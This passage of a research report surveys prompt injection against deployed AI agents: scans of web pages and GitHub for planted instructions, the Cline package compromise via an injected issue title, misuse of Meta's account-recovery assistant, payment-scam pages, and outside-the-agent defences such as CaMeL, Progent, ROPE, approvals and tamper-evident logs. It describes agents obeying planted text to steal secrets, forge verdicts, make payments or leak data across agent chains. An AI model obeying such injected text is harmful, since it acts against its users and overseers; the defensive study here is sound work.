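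Case reports can also identify a flaw's cause, though with more certainty for ordinary software than for models. When VS Code's developers found that the check ignored new files, they could change the check and test whether the bypass still worked. It is harder to explain why Ash accepted one wording of a rule and refused another. The study can show that the external document made the attack possible, but not which feature of the model made Ash comply.

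The reports contain little information about how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so a success rate cannot be calculated from their cases. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one succeeded, which could mean that the attack was difficult or just that nobody had yet thought to open a new channel.

Advisory counts are also hard to interpret. GitHub Copilot's six advisories in a year may mean that it had unusually many flaws, or that many skilled people examined a popular product and Microsoft published what they found. A product with no advisories may be safer, or its maker may not publish them. Microsoft's severity scores do not help either, because they estimate how much harm a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit, not how many people it has affected.

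A count of CVE numbers would not include the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Customers cannot measure its effect from the audit log, because the log is missing the document names they would need to count. Microsoft 365 keeps separate compliance records of conversations with Copilot, and comparing these with the audit log might reveal some of the gaps, but a company would first have to know to look for them.

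## Attacks and incidents observed in deployed systems

Disclosed flaws and staged attacks show what can go wrong, but not how often attackers target ordinary users' agents. To find out, researchers have searched public web pages and code repositories for planted instructions, and security companies have counted suspicious text in their customers' traffic. A few companies have explained how outsiders misused the authority of their AI systems.

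### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 27,860 matches, including tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly in groups, they kept the 12,075 that worked as instructions to a machine. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million.

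Those pages came from just 285 hosts, or roughly 285 websites. One operator can put the same line on thousands of pages, so the page count greatly overstates how many people are planting instructions.

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. They sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Injections |
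|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Redirect the model for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators wrote 78% of the injections, and the most common targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. This is still prompt injection, because a site's operator has no authority over a visitor's agent. But most of it looks more like an attempt to keep out unwanted AI visitors than an attempt to steal.

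Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. The study did not observe any real agent obeying an injection, and because the models only wrote summaries, the tests could not show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action.

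In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It searched for known injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. Google found few attempts to steal data, and little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published.

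Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen injections or several thousand.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. It also contains no private email, so neither scan could have found the text in the purchasing assistant's inbox. A site could also show its planted text only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a page without it.

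### Attacks on coding agents

GitHub is a better place to look for attacks on agents that have real permissions. Many software projects there use agents to sort bug reports (called issues) and review proposed code changes, and anyone with an account can write text those agents will read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents.

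The study counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make another person's or project's agent act against its owner's interests. It found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets from the agent's environment. Another 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, including 11 by a single account that wanted agents to promote its projects. The other eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example with a fake note that an issue had already passed review.

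The attacks were rare but often well prepared. More than half targeted an agent the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up beforehand.

Nakibly and Babo work at Radware, which sells security products, but their finding that attacks are rare is unlikely to help its sales. They did not investigate whether any of the 43 attacks had succeeded. When they replayed the attacks offline with simulated tools, a small OpenAI model carried out eight of them fully or partly, and four other models carried out none.

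Of 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems, 1,519 came from projects coordinating their own agents, not from attackers. In ten projects, 47 of these messages recorded an approval or a skipped check as plain text in a public discussion. Anyone who can comment can type the same text, so an agent that accepts the text without checking who wrote it would let a stranger grant permission. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the agents check who wrote the messages, and saw no attack that copied a project's real approval message.

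### Payment scams and rising detections

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. In the second, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed AI systems to treat it as the official site. Zscaler also found ten GitHub repositories from the first attacker that linked to similar sites.

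Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the first site with 26 models. Four of them paid, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved. In tests with the fake DeBank site, two models wrongly accepted it under some conditions, but none did when they could also see the real site.

These tests don't show that an agent outside Zscaler's laboratory ever paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier attacks. Zscaler, which sells a product that detects such pages, still described its test results as "measurable real-world impact".

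OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, expands the claim further. Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns. Anyone counting incidents from that monitor would include a loss that Zscaler's report does not establish.

According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point takes this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because text planted in documents tends to be longer. But a user can also paste in a long text to get around a model's rules, so length is only a rough indicator of indirect injection.

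More attacks could explain the rise, but so could new customers or a more sensitive detector. Check Point also sells security products, which may give it an interest in reporting a rise. Automatic labels can be badly wrong. In the GitHub study, a model classed 1,019 items as attacks, but human review confirmed only 32. A correct detection shows that the text arrived, not that an agent obeyed it.

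*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August some signs that criminals are building tools for injection. Forcepoint, a security company, found the same injection templates on several websites and thought this suggested "organized tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared templates are weak evidence of organised crime, because site owners also copy them to keep AI crawlers out. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

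### The Cline package

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025 the company set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues and let it run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine that did the sorting.

The sorting agent could read the project's code and edit issues but not publish software. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could gain access to those credentials by leaving files in that storage for the release process to load.

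Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one working.

On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an open-source software agent, which they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code and calls the impact on users low. That describes what happened fairly, but someone could have used the same credential to publish much more harmful software.

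Cline confirms the injection flaw and the misuse of the credential, but says only that an attacker "could" have used injection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says the attacker "reportedly" did. The best evidence that the attacker used injection is in Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which reports that on 28 January an unknown account opened an issue with an injection in its title, apparently copied from a repository where Khan had been testing the flaw.

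About five minutes later, the account renamed the issue "user error" and closed it. The issue is no longer on GitHub. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a separate record of public GitHub activity that the attacker could not edit. He could not recover the files that the injected instruction would have made the agent run. The archive proves that someone attempted the injection, but the claim that the credential was stolen through it is still an inference, though a well-supported one.

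Cline used other records to establish how far the damage went, comparing every release since December with its code history and the logs of its release process. It found only one unauthorised version. But after staff deleted the wrong credential, a management page misled them by showing no active credentials, because it did not list the one that still worked.

Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on that page. It has also stopped using long-lived npm credentials, and each new release carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the release run that produced it.

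### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta's assistant for recovering Instagram accounts was authorized to start password resets, and outsiders used it to get reset links for other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, after instructions for tricking the assistant spread on Telegram, attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

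Meta blames the breach on a missing check, not on the model being tricked. In *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, Devitt (2026) quotes a Meta lawyer who wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta attributed the bug to a separate code path. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* explains that this code should have confirmed that the email address belonged to the account.

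Meta has an obvious reason to blame ordinary code instead of its AI product, but its explanation is specific and matches the repair. Meta removed the faulty code and promised better email verification. The attackers made their requests directly in the support chat, so this was not indirect injection. They may not have needed injection, because the service offered resets to everyone. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because outsiders used its authority over accounts they did not own.

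Stack Overflow argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, but also that a human support worker might have become suspicious and refused. If a person could have prevented some thefts by refusing suspicious requests, a model might have too, though an ownership check would be more reliable than either.

Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May, the day Meta discovered it and word of the method began to spread on Telegram. Meta later used the password-reset records to estimate the damage. It counted 20,225 users without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered.

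TechYes' *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as calling 20,225 an "upper bound", because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The records showed each reset, but not always who had requested it. This Week in Security reported the same number as a minimum, writing that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people".

### What the counts miss

A low count of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because the count depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many of the successes anyone notices. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and two incidents become known. Only two attempts may have worked, a success rate of 0.02%, with the victims noticing both. Or 200 may have worked, a success rate of 2%, with the victims noticing one in a hundred.

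Victims probably miss some successful attacks. A concealed attack leaves no sign in the agent's reply, and the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an audit log can have gaps too. Outsiders could also see the results of both confirmed incidents, which were an altered package in a public registry and defaced accounts of well-known people. If the purchasing assistant sent 4,200 euros to the wrong account, only the company and its supplier might notice, and they might mistake it for a clerical error.

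Disclosure rules add to this bias. Meta's figures became public through notices to state authorities about compromised accounts. A company that loses money to a fraudulent invoice may have no similar duty to tell anyone.

High detection counts are equally weak evidence of harm, because they include nuisance text, false alarms and instructions that no agent read. A careful count can also leave out the cases that matter most. Nakibly and Babo's search covered GitHub issues from January 2026, but they counted only hidden text, so their 43 attacks exclude the injection aimed at Cline, which was in an issue's visible title.

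## Tests of authorisation enforced outside the agent

In 2026 the software security group OWASP released version 1.0 of its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). According to Jing (2026) in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the standard requires application code or a policy engine to enforce access decisions for an agent's actions, and forbids the model from making them.

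The theoretical argument supports requiring authorisation to be enforced outside the agent, but a company can't use it to estimate how many attacks such a system would stop or how much ordinary work it would block. Researchers have measured both, mostly in AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks and in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where an agent often has to change its plan because of something it has read.

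### Separating the planner from the reader

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as the amount on an invoice, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can use the label in a tool call but never receives the stored text, so an instruction in an email cannot reach it.

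Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a working version, CaMeL, in 2025. CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program from the user's request (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). For the purchasing assistant, the program might fetch the new invoices, have the quarantined model extract each amount and account number, and then call the payment tool. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and records the sources of each value. Before every tool call, it checks the values against the company's policies.

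The policies are needed because separating the models does not protect the values. The outsider's text cannot add a payment to the program, but it might cause the quarantined model to return the outsider's account number as the supplier's, and the program would then pay the outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. If software tags each value with its source, a monitor can refuse to send that reply. An attacker who can see the contents of refused requests might still learn something about the notes, so the system should reveal only which tool it refused.

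Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They made 949 attacks on each of five models, with CaMeL's policies turned off, so the results reflect the separation alone. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, including GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero, though the researchers warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks. The test therefore shows that CaMeL protects a vulnerable model well, but it can't show how much CaMeL would add to a strong model under a determined attack.

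CaMeL also made the agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The main reason is that the privileged model must write the program before the data is read. If an invoice refers to a contract in another system, an ordinary agent can look it up, but CaMeL can take only the steps already written into its program. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or different dates, and the program continued anyway.

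*Twin Agent*, by Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), loosens the separation. One agent reads everything but cannot act, and it sends short hints to a second agent that can act but doesn't see the untrusted text. The researchers report that this prevents injections while preserving most of the agent's usefulness in programming and office tasks. Its security depends on their observation that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long, which makes them unlikely to fit in a short hint. But a short hint could still contain the outsider's account number instead of the supplier's, and the detector that scans each hint for injections would find no instruction in it.

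### When several agents work together

Running CaMeL inside each agent doesn't fully protect a group of agents. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator included the resulting summary in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

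Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted text, because some request will always let that text reach another agent as an instruction.

The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. With this remedy in place, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The task completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

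The interpreter can miss influence that passes through a condition. A value may keep its "trusted" label even though untrusted text determined which branch of the program set it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk tracked conditions in ordinary programs to catch this influence.

### Checking each tool call against written rules

A company can also put a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task. For the purchasing assistant, one rule might combine the 5,000-euro limit with the company's list of supplier accounts.

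Few companies could write rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a model write them. The model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, these rules allow only a search for that email. If the email asks for a summary on Slack, the model then proposes a rule that allows the agent to post there.

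An injection could use the same step to ask for more permissions. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, to compare the old rules with the proposed ones. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any broader set of rules needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

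With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the share of completed tasks about the same. To imitate a careless user, the system approved every request for broader permissions in this test. When a person reviewed the rules and removed inappropriate ones, no attack succeeded.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Progent against an adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo*. A language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, with feedback only on whether earlier versions had worked. The rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 7.7% of cases with Progent and 52.4% without any defence. The PIGuard filter, which had stopped every fixed attack on the same model, let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Progent held up better because its rules apply to the agent's actions, but the model that updates those rules still reads untrusted text.

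*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Models also make mistakes when they write rules. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded against Progent, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules that drew on further human knowledge reduced that rate to zero.

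Even perfect rules do not stop harm caused by actions the agent is allowed to take, and Shi and colleagues exclude such harm from Progent's scope. A seller could still persuade a shopping agent to prefer its product, as in the simulated-shopper experiments, because the agent is allowed to buy any of the products. An injection could also cause the purchasing assistant to pay a genuine supplier twice. The company could prevent this by having the payment system match each payment to an unpaid invoice, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

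### Tracking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks where an action's most sensitive values came from to determine whether to allow the action. The purchasing example shows how this works.

Before the assistant handles any requests, the company lists the tools that can change something and the arguments an attacker could use to do harm. For the payment tool, the obvious one is the recipient's account number. The company also sets a default rule for where each argument's value may come from.

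The employee then asks the assistant to deal with the new invoices. A model called the router reads her request and some trusted facts about her account, but no emails, and adjusts the rules for this task. Suppose it requires the account number to appear either in her request or in the company's own record of past payments.

The assistant now works as usual and opens the supplier's email, which contains the outsider's text. Software outside the agent labels each piece of incoming text with its origin. It bases each label on facts such as an email's verified sender and ignores any claims in the text about itself.

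If the misled assistant tries to pay the outsider, the software searches the accepted sources for that exact account number, doesn't find it and refuses the payment. The check doesn't use a model, so rewording the email cannot change the result. A payment to the supplier's usual account would go through, because that number is in the payment record.

If the employee had asked the assistant to use the bank details in the supplier's email, the router could have accepted account numbers from the supplier's verified address, and the outsider's number would have passed too. ROPE shares this weakness with *Conflux*, since both depend on knowing who really wrote each text.

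Checks enforced outside the agent can also block legitimate payments to a new supplier. In one of the ROPE tests, a user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The electricity company's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so the software refused the payment.

The payment record also needs protection. If the assistant could add the outsider's account number to it, a payment to that account would pass next month's check. ROPE therefore requires any value the agent writes into a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as the later checks that rely on that value. GitHub Copilot's approval setting lacked this kind of protection because the agent could edit it.

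Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with four models on AgentDyn. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and the agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence. For GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, and the task completion rate from 46.7% to 36.7%. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference.

Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 fixed attacks still succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply, which recommended a hotel the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could edit. ROPE's rules about origins did not cover the harmful part of any of these attacks.

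ROPE also interfered with legitimate tasks. In runs without any attack, 96 of 411 tasks failed after ROPE refused a tool call. In 83 of those, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

The results also depend on the choice of router. Over 60 AgentDyn tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two of the default rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. With Gemini as the router, the attack success rate was 5.8%. Ma and colleagues could reduce it to zero by ignoring every change that loosened a rule, but GPT-4o-mini then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of its tasks with the cheaper routers.

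Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph, which has a model list the permitted steps before it reads any emails, also checks where the values used in those steps come from. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. The agent may book a flight, but the flight code has to come from the flight search, so AuthGraph refuses the planted one. Without this check, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%.

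When AuthGraph cannot find the exact value in the permitted source, it may use a language model to judge whether the value came from there. This helps when the agent has legitimately reworded something, but it lets a model make some access decisions, which AISVS rules out.

ROPE and AuthGraph both permit more than *Conflux*, which checks the permissions of everyone who influenced an action. An injection that makes the assistant pay the wrong one of two known suppliers would pass a check on where the account number came from.

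### The cost in completed work

Wang and colleagues compared several defences using GPT-4o. The running times are for AgentDojo, relative to an agent without a defence.

| Design | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% | 1.0 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 9.2 |
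| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% | 1.6 |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% | 1.9 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but that is not much of an achievement because the agent also completed none of its tasks. Progent did almost as well as AuthGraph on AgentDojo but completed few of AgentDyn's tasks. A company that always processes invoices in the same steps would probably lose little work under any of these designs except CaMeL, but a company with more varied requests could lose most of its work under Progent as well.

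The comparison comes from AuthGraph's developers, who had a reason to want their own system to do well. However, CaMeL also completed no AgentDyn tasks in the ROPE tests, and Progent completed few, although Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival design too. GPT-4o is also an old model, and CaMeL's losses on AssetOpsBench were smaller with stronger models, so the table probably exaggerates the losses CaMeL would cause today.

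### Four roles and 313 test cases

Jing, an independent researcher, tests whether the software around an agent would let a harmful action run once the agent has decided to take it. Each test begins with a proposed action, so the tests do not measure how often injections succeed.

The design applies *separation of duties*, the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. It has four roles:

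- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- The auditor regularly reviews the log of decisions and actions.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. The implementation has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, so it is far easier to examine than a language model. Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor is that it be small enough to examine. The agent can submit a text command or a structured form that names the operation and the files. If the agent uses the form, the gate does not have to interpret a command's wording.

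Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 dangerous commands disguised to get past the rules. Another 31 tamper with approvals or reuse them, and the remaining 32 break part of the system to see whether it then refuses to act.

Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system, from no checks to the full design. The table shows the five main ones. Its attack figures cover 117 of the disguised commands, because the other five could never have run.

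| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check for changed files | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another version accepted only structured forms. Just 18 of the attacks could be submitted that way, and this version permitted 22.2% of them.

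The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, which restricts the files that a program can change. The gate has to recognise a dangerous command from its description, so a well-disguised command can get past it, but the sandbox acts when the program tries to change a file, whatever the command looked like.

The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals, which affected 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate had approved these tasks, but they involved files outside the area where the sandbox allowed changes. With so few tasks, the true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Using the same list of permitted folders for the gate and the sandbox should prevent some of them.

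Jing calculated the 7.7% from a simulation of the sandbox, then ran some of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of these five was among the five that the simulation had predicted. In one case, the real sandbox allowed a deletion on another drive that the simulation had assumed it would block.

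A direct comparison is better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off let 45 previously blocked commands run, and no command that ran with it on was blocked with it off.

These results come from one author, who designed both the system and the benchmark and tested them on a single Windows computer. Attacks designed by other people might expose weaknesses that Jing did not think of. The 7.7% also leaves out some failures. The full version's false-allow rate, a separate measure of harmful actions it permitted but should have stopped, was 23.0%.

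### Telling the model to ask first

Jing also tested the alternative of using no such software and instructing the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were given this instruction, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

That number needs careful interpretation because Jing's headline figures count a request for approval as permission, on the reasoning that a hijacked agent working alone might approve its own request. A model that stopped to ask a person, exactly as instructed, would therefore count as a failure. Fewer of these operations would go ahead if a person were available to answer.

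The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A payment limit in ordinary code gives the same answer every time, so a company can test it once and rely on the result until someone changes the code.

Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised attacks in its sample and blocked 1 of 30 ordinary tasks. Jing's full system, which was tested on a different set of cases, permitted far fewer attacks but blocked a larger share of ordinary work.

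### What an approval has to cover

Suppose an employee approves a request to "pay the printing firm's invoice". If the approval covers only that description, a hijacked assistant can change the account number afterwards. If the approval stays valid after the payment, the assistant can make the same payment again. The approval therefore has to specify the amount, the account and the invoice, and expire once the payment system has used it.

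Jing's early versions had both weaknesses. At first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

Jing then tied each approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. Changing the file changes the digest, so the executor compares the file's current digest with the approved one just before it runs anything. After that, none of the seven attempts worked. The share of the benchmark's tampering cases that the system blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

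Approvals were also reusable at first, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. After each approval was limited to a single use, the system blocked every such attempt. The executor itself records each use, so a fault elsewhere cannot leave a used approval valid.

Jing found these flaws by running attacks, not by reviewing the design. Testing also revealed a bug that made part of the system refuse every request, which had looked like strict security in the overall results.

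### People and agents as approvers

People soon stop reading approval requests if they get too many, so Progent asks for approval only when an agent needs broader permissions, which happened in 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo. In Jing's design, the system refuses a request if the employee doesn't answer it.

Reducing the number of approval requests does not make each one easier to judge. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) argue in *When Child Inherits* that human approval shifts responsibility for security onto users, who may know little about it. Shi and colleagues accept that a user can undo Progent's protection by approving the wrong expansion of permissions. Jing points out that an agent could persuade a person to grant it wider access, but did not test this.

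A request to pay 4,200 euros to the printing firm looks routine to the employee at the purchasing company. If the payment system also shows that the account is new, along with the account the company used last time, she has a reason to call the supplier even if she does not understand prompt injection.

Some companies might have a second agent give the approval instead. Microsoft's guidance, which Jing cites, describes financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Jing also cites the security company Kovrr, which warns that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can approve theirs by going through one another.

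A second agent is not an independent approver if the same injection can reach both. The planted instruction in the job-applicant database passed through two agents before a third followed it. An agent that validates invoices would also have to read the supplier's email. The validating agent could still notice an odd invoice that the first agent missed, but its approval alone should not be enough to release the money.

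## Logs the agent cannot write or alter

Checks outside the agent still let some harmful actions through, and people may dispute actions that the checks rightly allowed. In both cases, someone has to find out afterwards what happened. If 4,200 euros went to the wrong account, the purchasing company's accountant needs a record that doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote about the payment.

### Where an entry should come from

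The enforcement point is the best place to write log entries, because every payment passes through it and the agent does not control it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. The gateway checks each tool call and logs its decision before the action can run. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it cannot edit the log or the rules.

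An entry written before the action shows only that the gateway allowed it. The payment could still fail, so the payment system should add the result afterwards under the same reference number. The facts in both entries have to come from the action itself, which seems not to have been the case with Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the *harness*, the software that runs the agent's loop, and found no such record in any of them. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself writes. A language model audited the source code, and a second model from another company also found no framework that passed.

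A harness's log is better evidence than the agent's final reply, because the model does not choose the log's wording. But an attacker who can use the agent's tools to change the harness or edit its files can change the log too.

### What an entry needs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. For the fraudulent payment, they might look like this:

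| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The employee, through the purchasing assistant |
| What the agent proposed | A payment of 4,200 euros for the supplier's invoice |
| What the agent had read | The supplier's email, with a digest of its exact text |
| The decision | Allowed under version 3 of the payment rules |
| Human approval | None, because the amount was under 5,000 euros |
| What ran | A transfer with this amount, account number and invoice number |
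| The result | The bank accepted the transfer at 9.14 |
| The software | The versions of the agent and its payment tool |

A log entry needs the exact arguments as much as an approval does. Zhao and colleagues found them missing from a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

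Both the proposed action and the action that ran are also worth recording, since a difference between them shows that something changed after the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's private reasoning. It would be another account written by the agent, it varies between models, it may contain sensitive information, and some providers forbid customers to log it.

### Four properties of a log

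A log with all these fields can still be unreliable or useless. Four properties matter, and a log can have any of them without the others:

- *Integrity* means that nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it.
- *Completeness* means that every relevant action has an entry.
- *Truth* means that each entry matches what happened.
- *Readability* means that a person can find and understand the right entry in time to use it.

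Cryptography helps mainly with integrity.

### Hash chains

A *hash function* calculates a digest (also called a hash), the kind of short code that Jing used to detect changes to an approved file. A *hash chain* uses these codes to link the entries of a log. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end, each chain value is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

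where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the purchasing company's log has three entries:

- $e_1$: at 9.12 the assistant opened the supplier's email.
- $e_2$: at 9.14 the payment system sent 4,200 euros to the outsider's account.
- $e_3$: at 9.15 the assistant replied to the employee.

The log stores $h_1 = H(h_0 \| e_1)$, $h_2 = H(h_1 \| e_2)$ and $h_3 = H(h_2 \| e_3)$ next to the entries. Later the outsider gets into the log file and replaces the account number in $e_2$ with the supplier's. $h_1$ is still correct, but hashing the changed entry gives $h_2'$, which doesn't match the stored $h_2$, so anyone who checks the chain can see that something is wrong.

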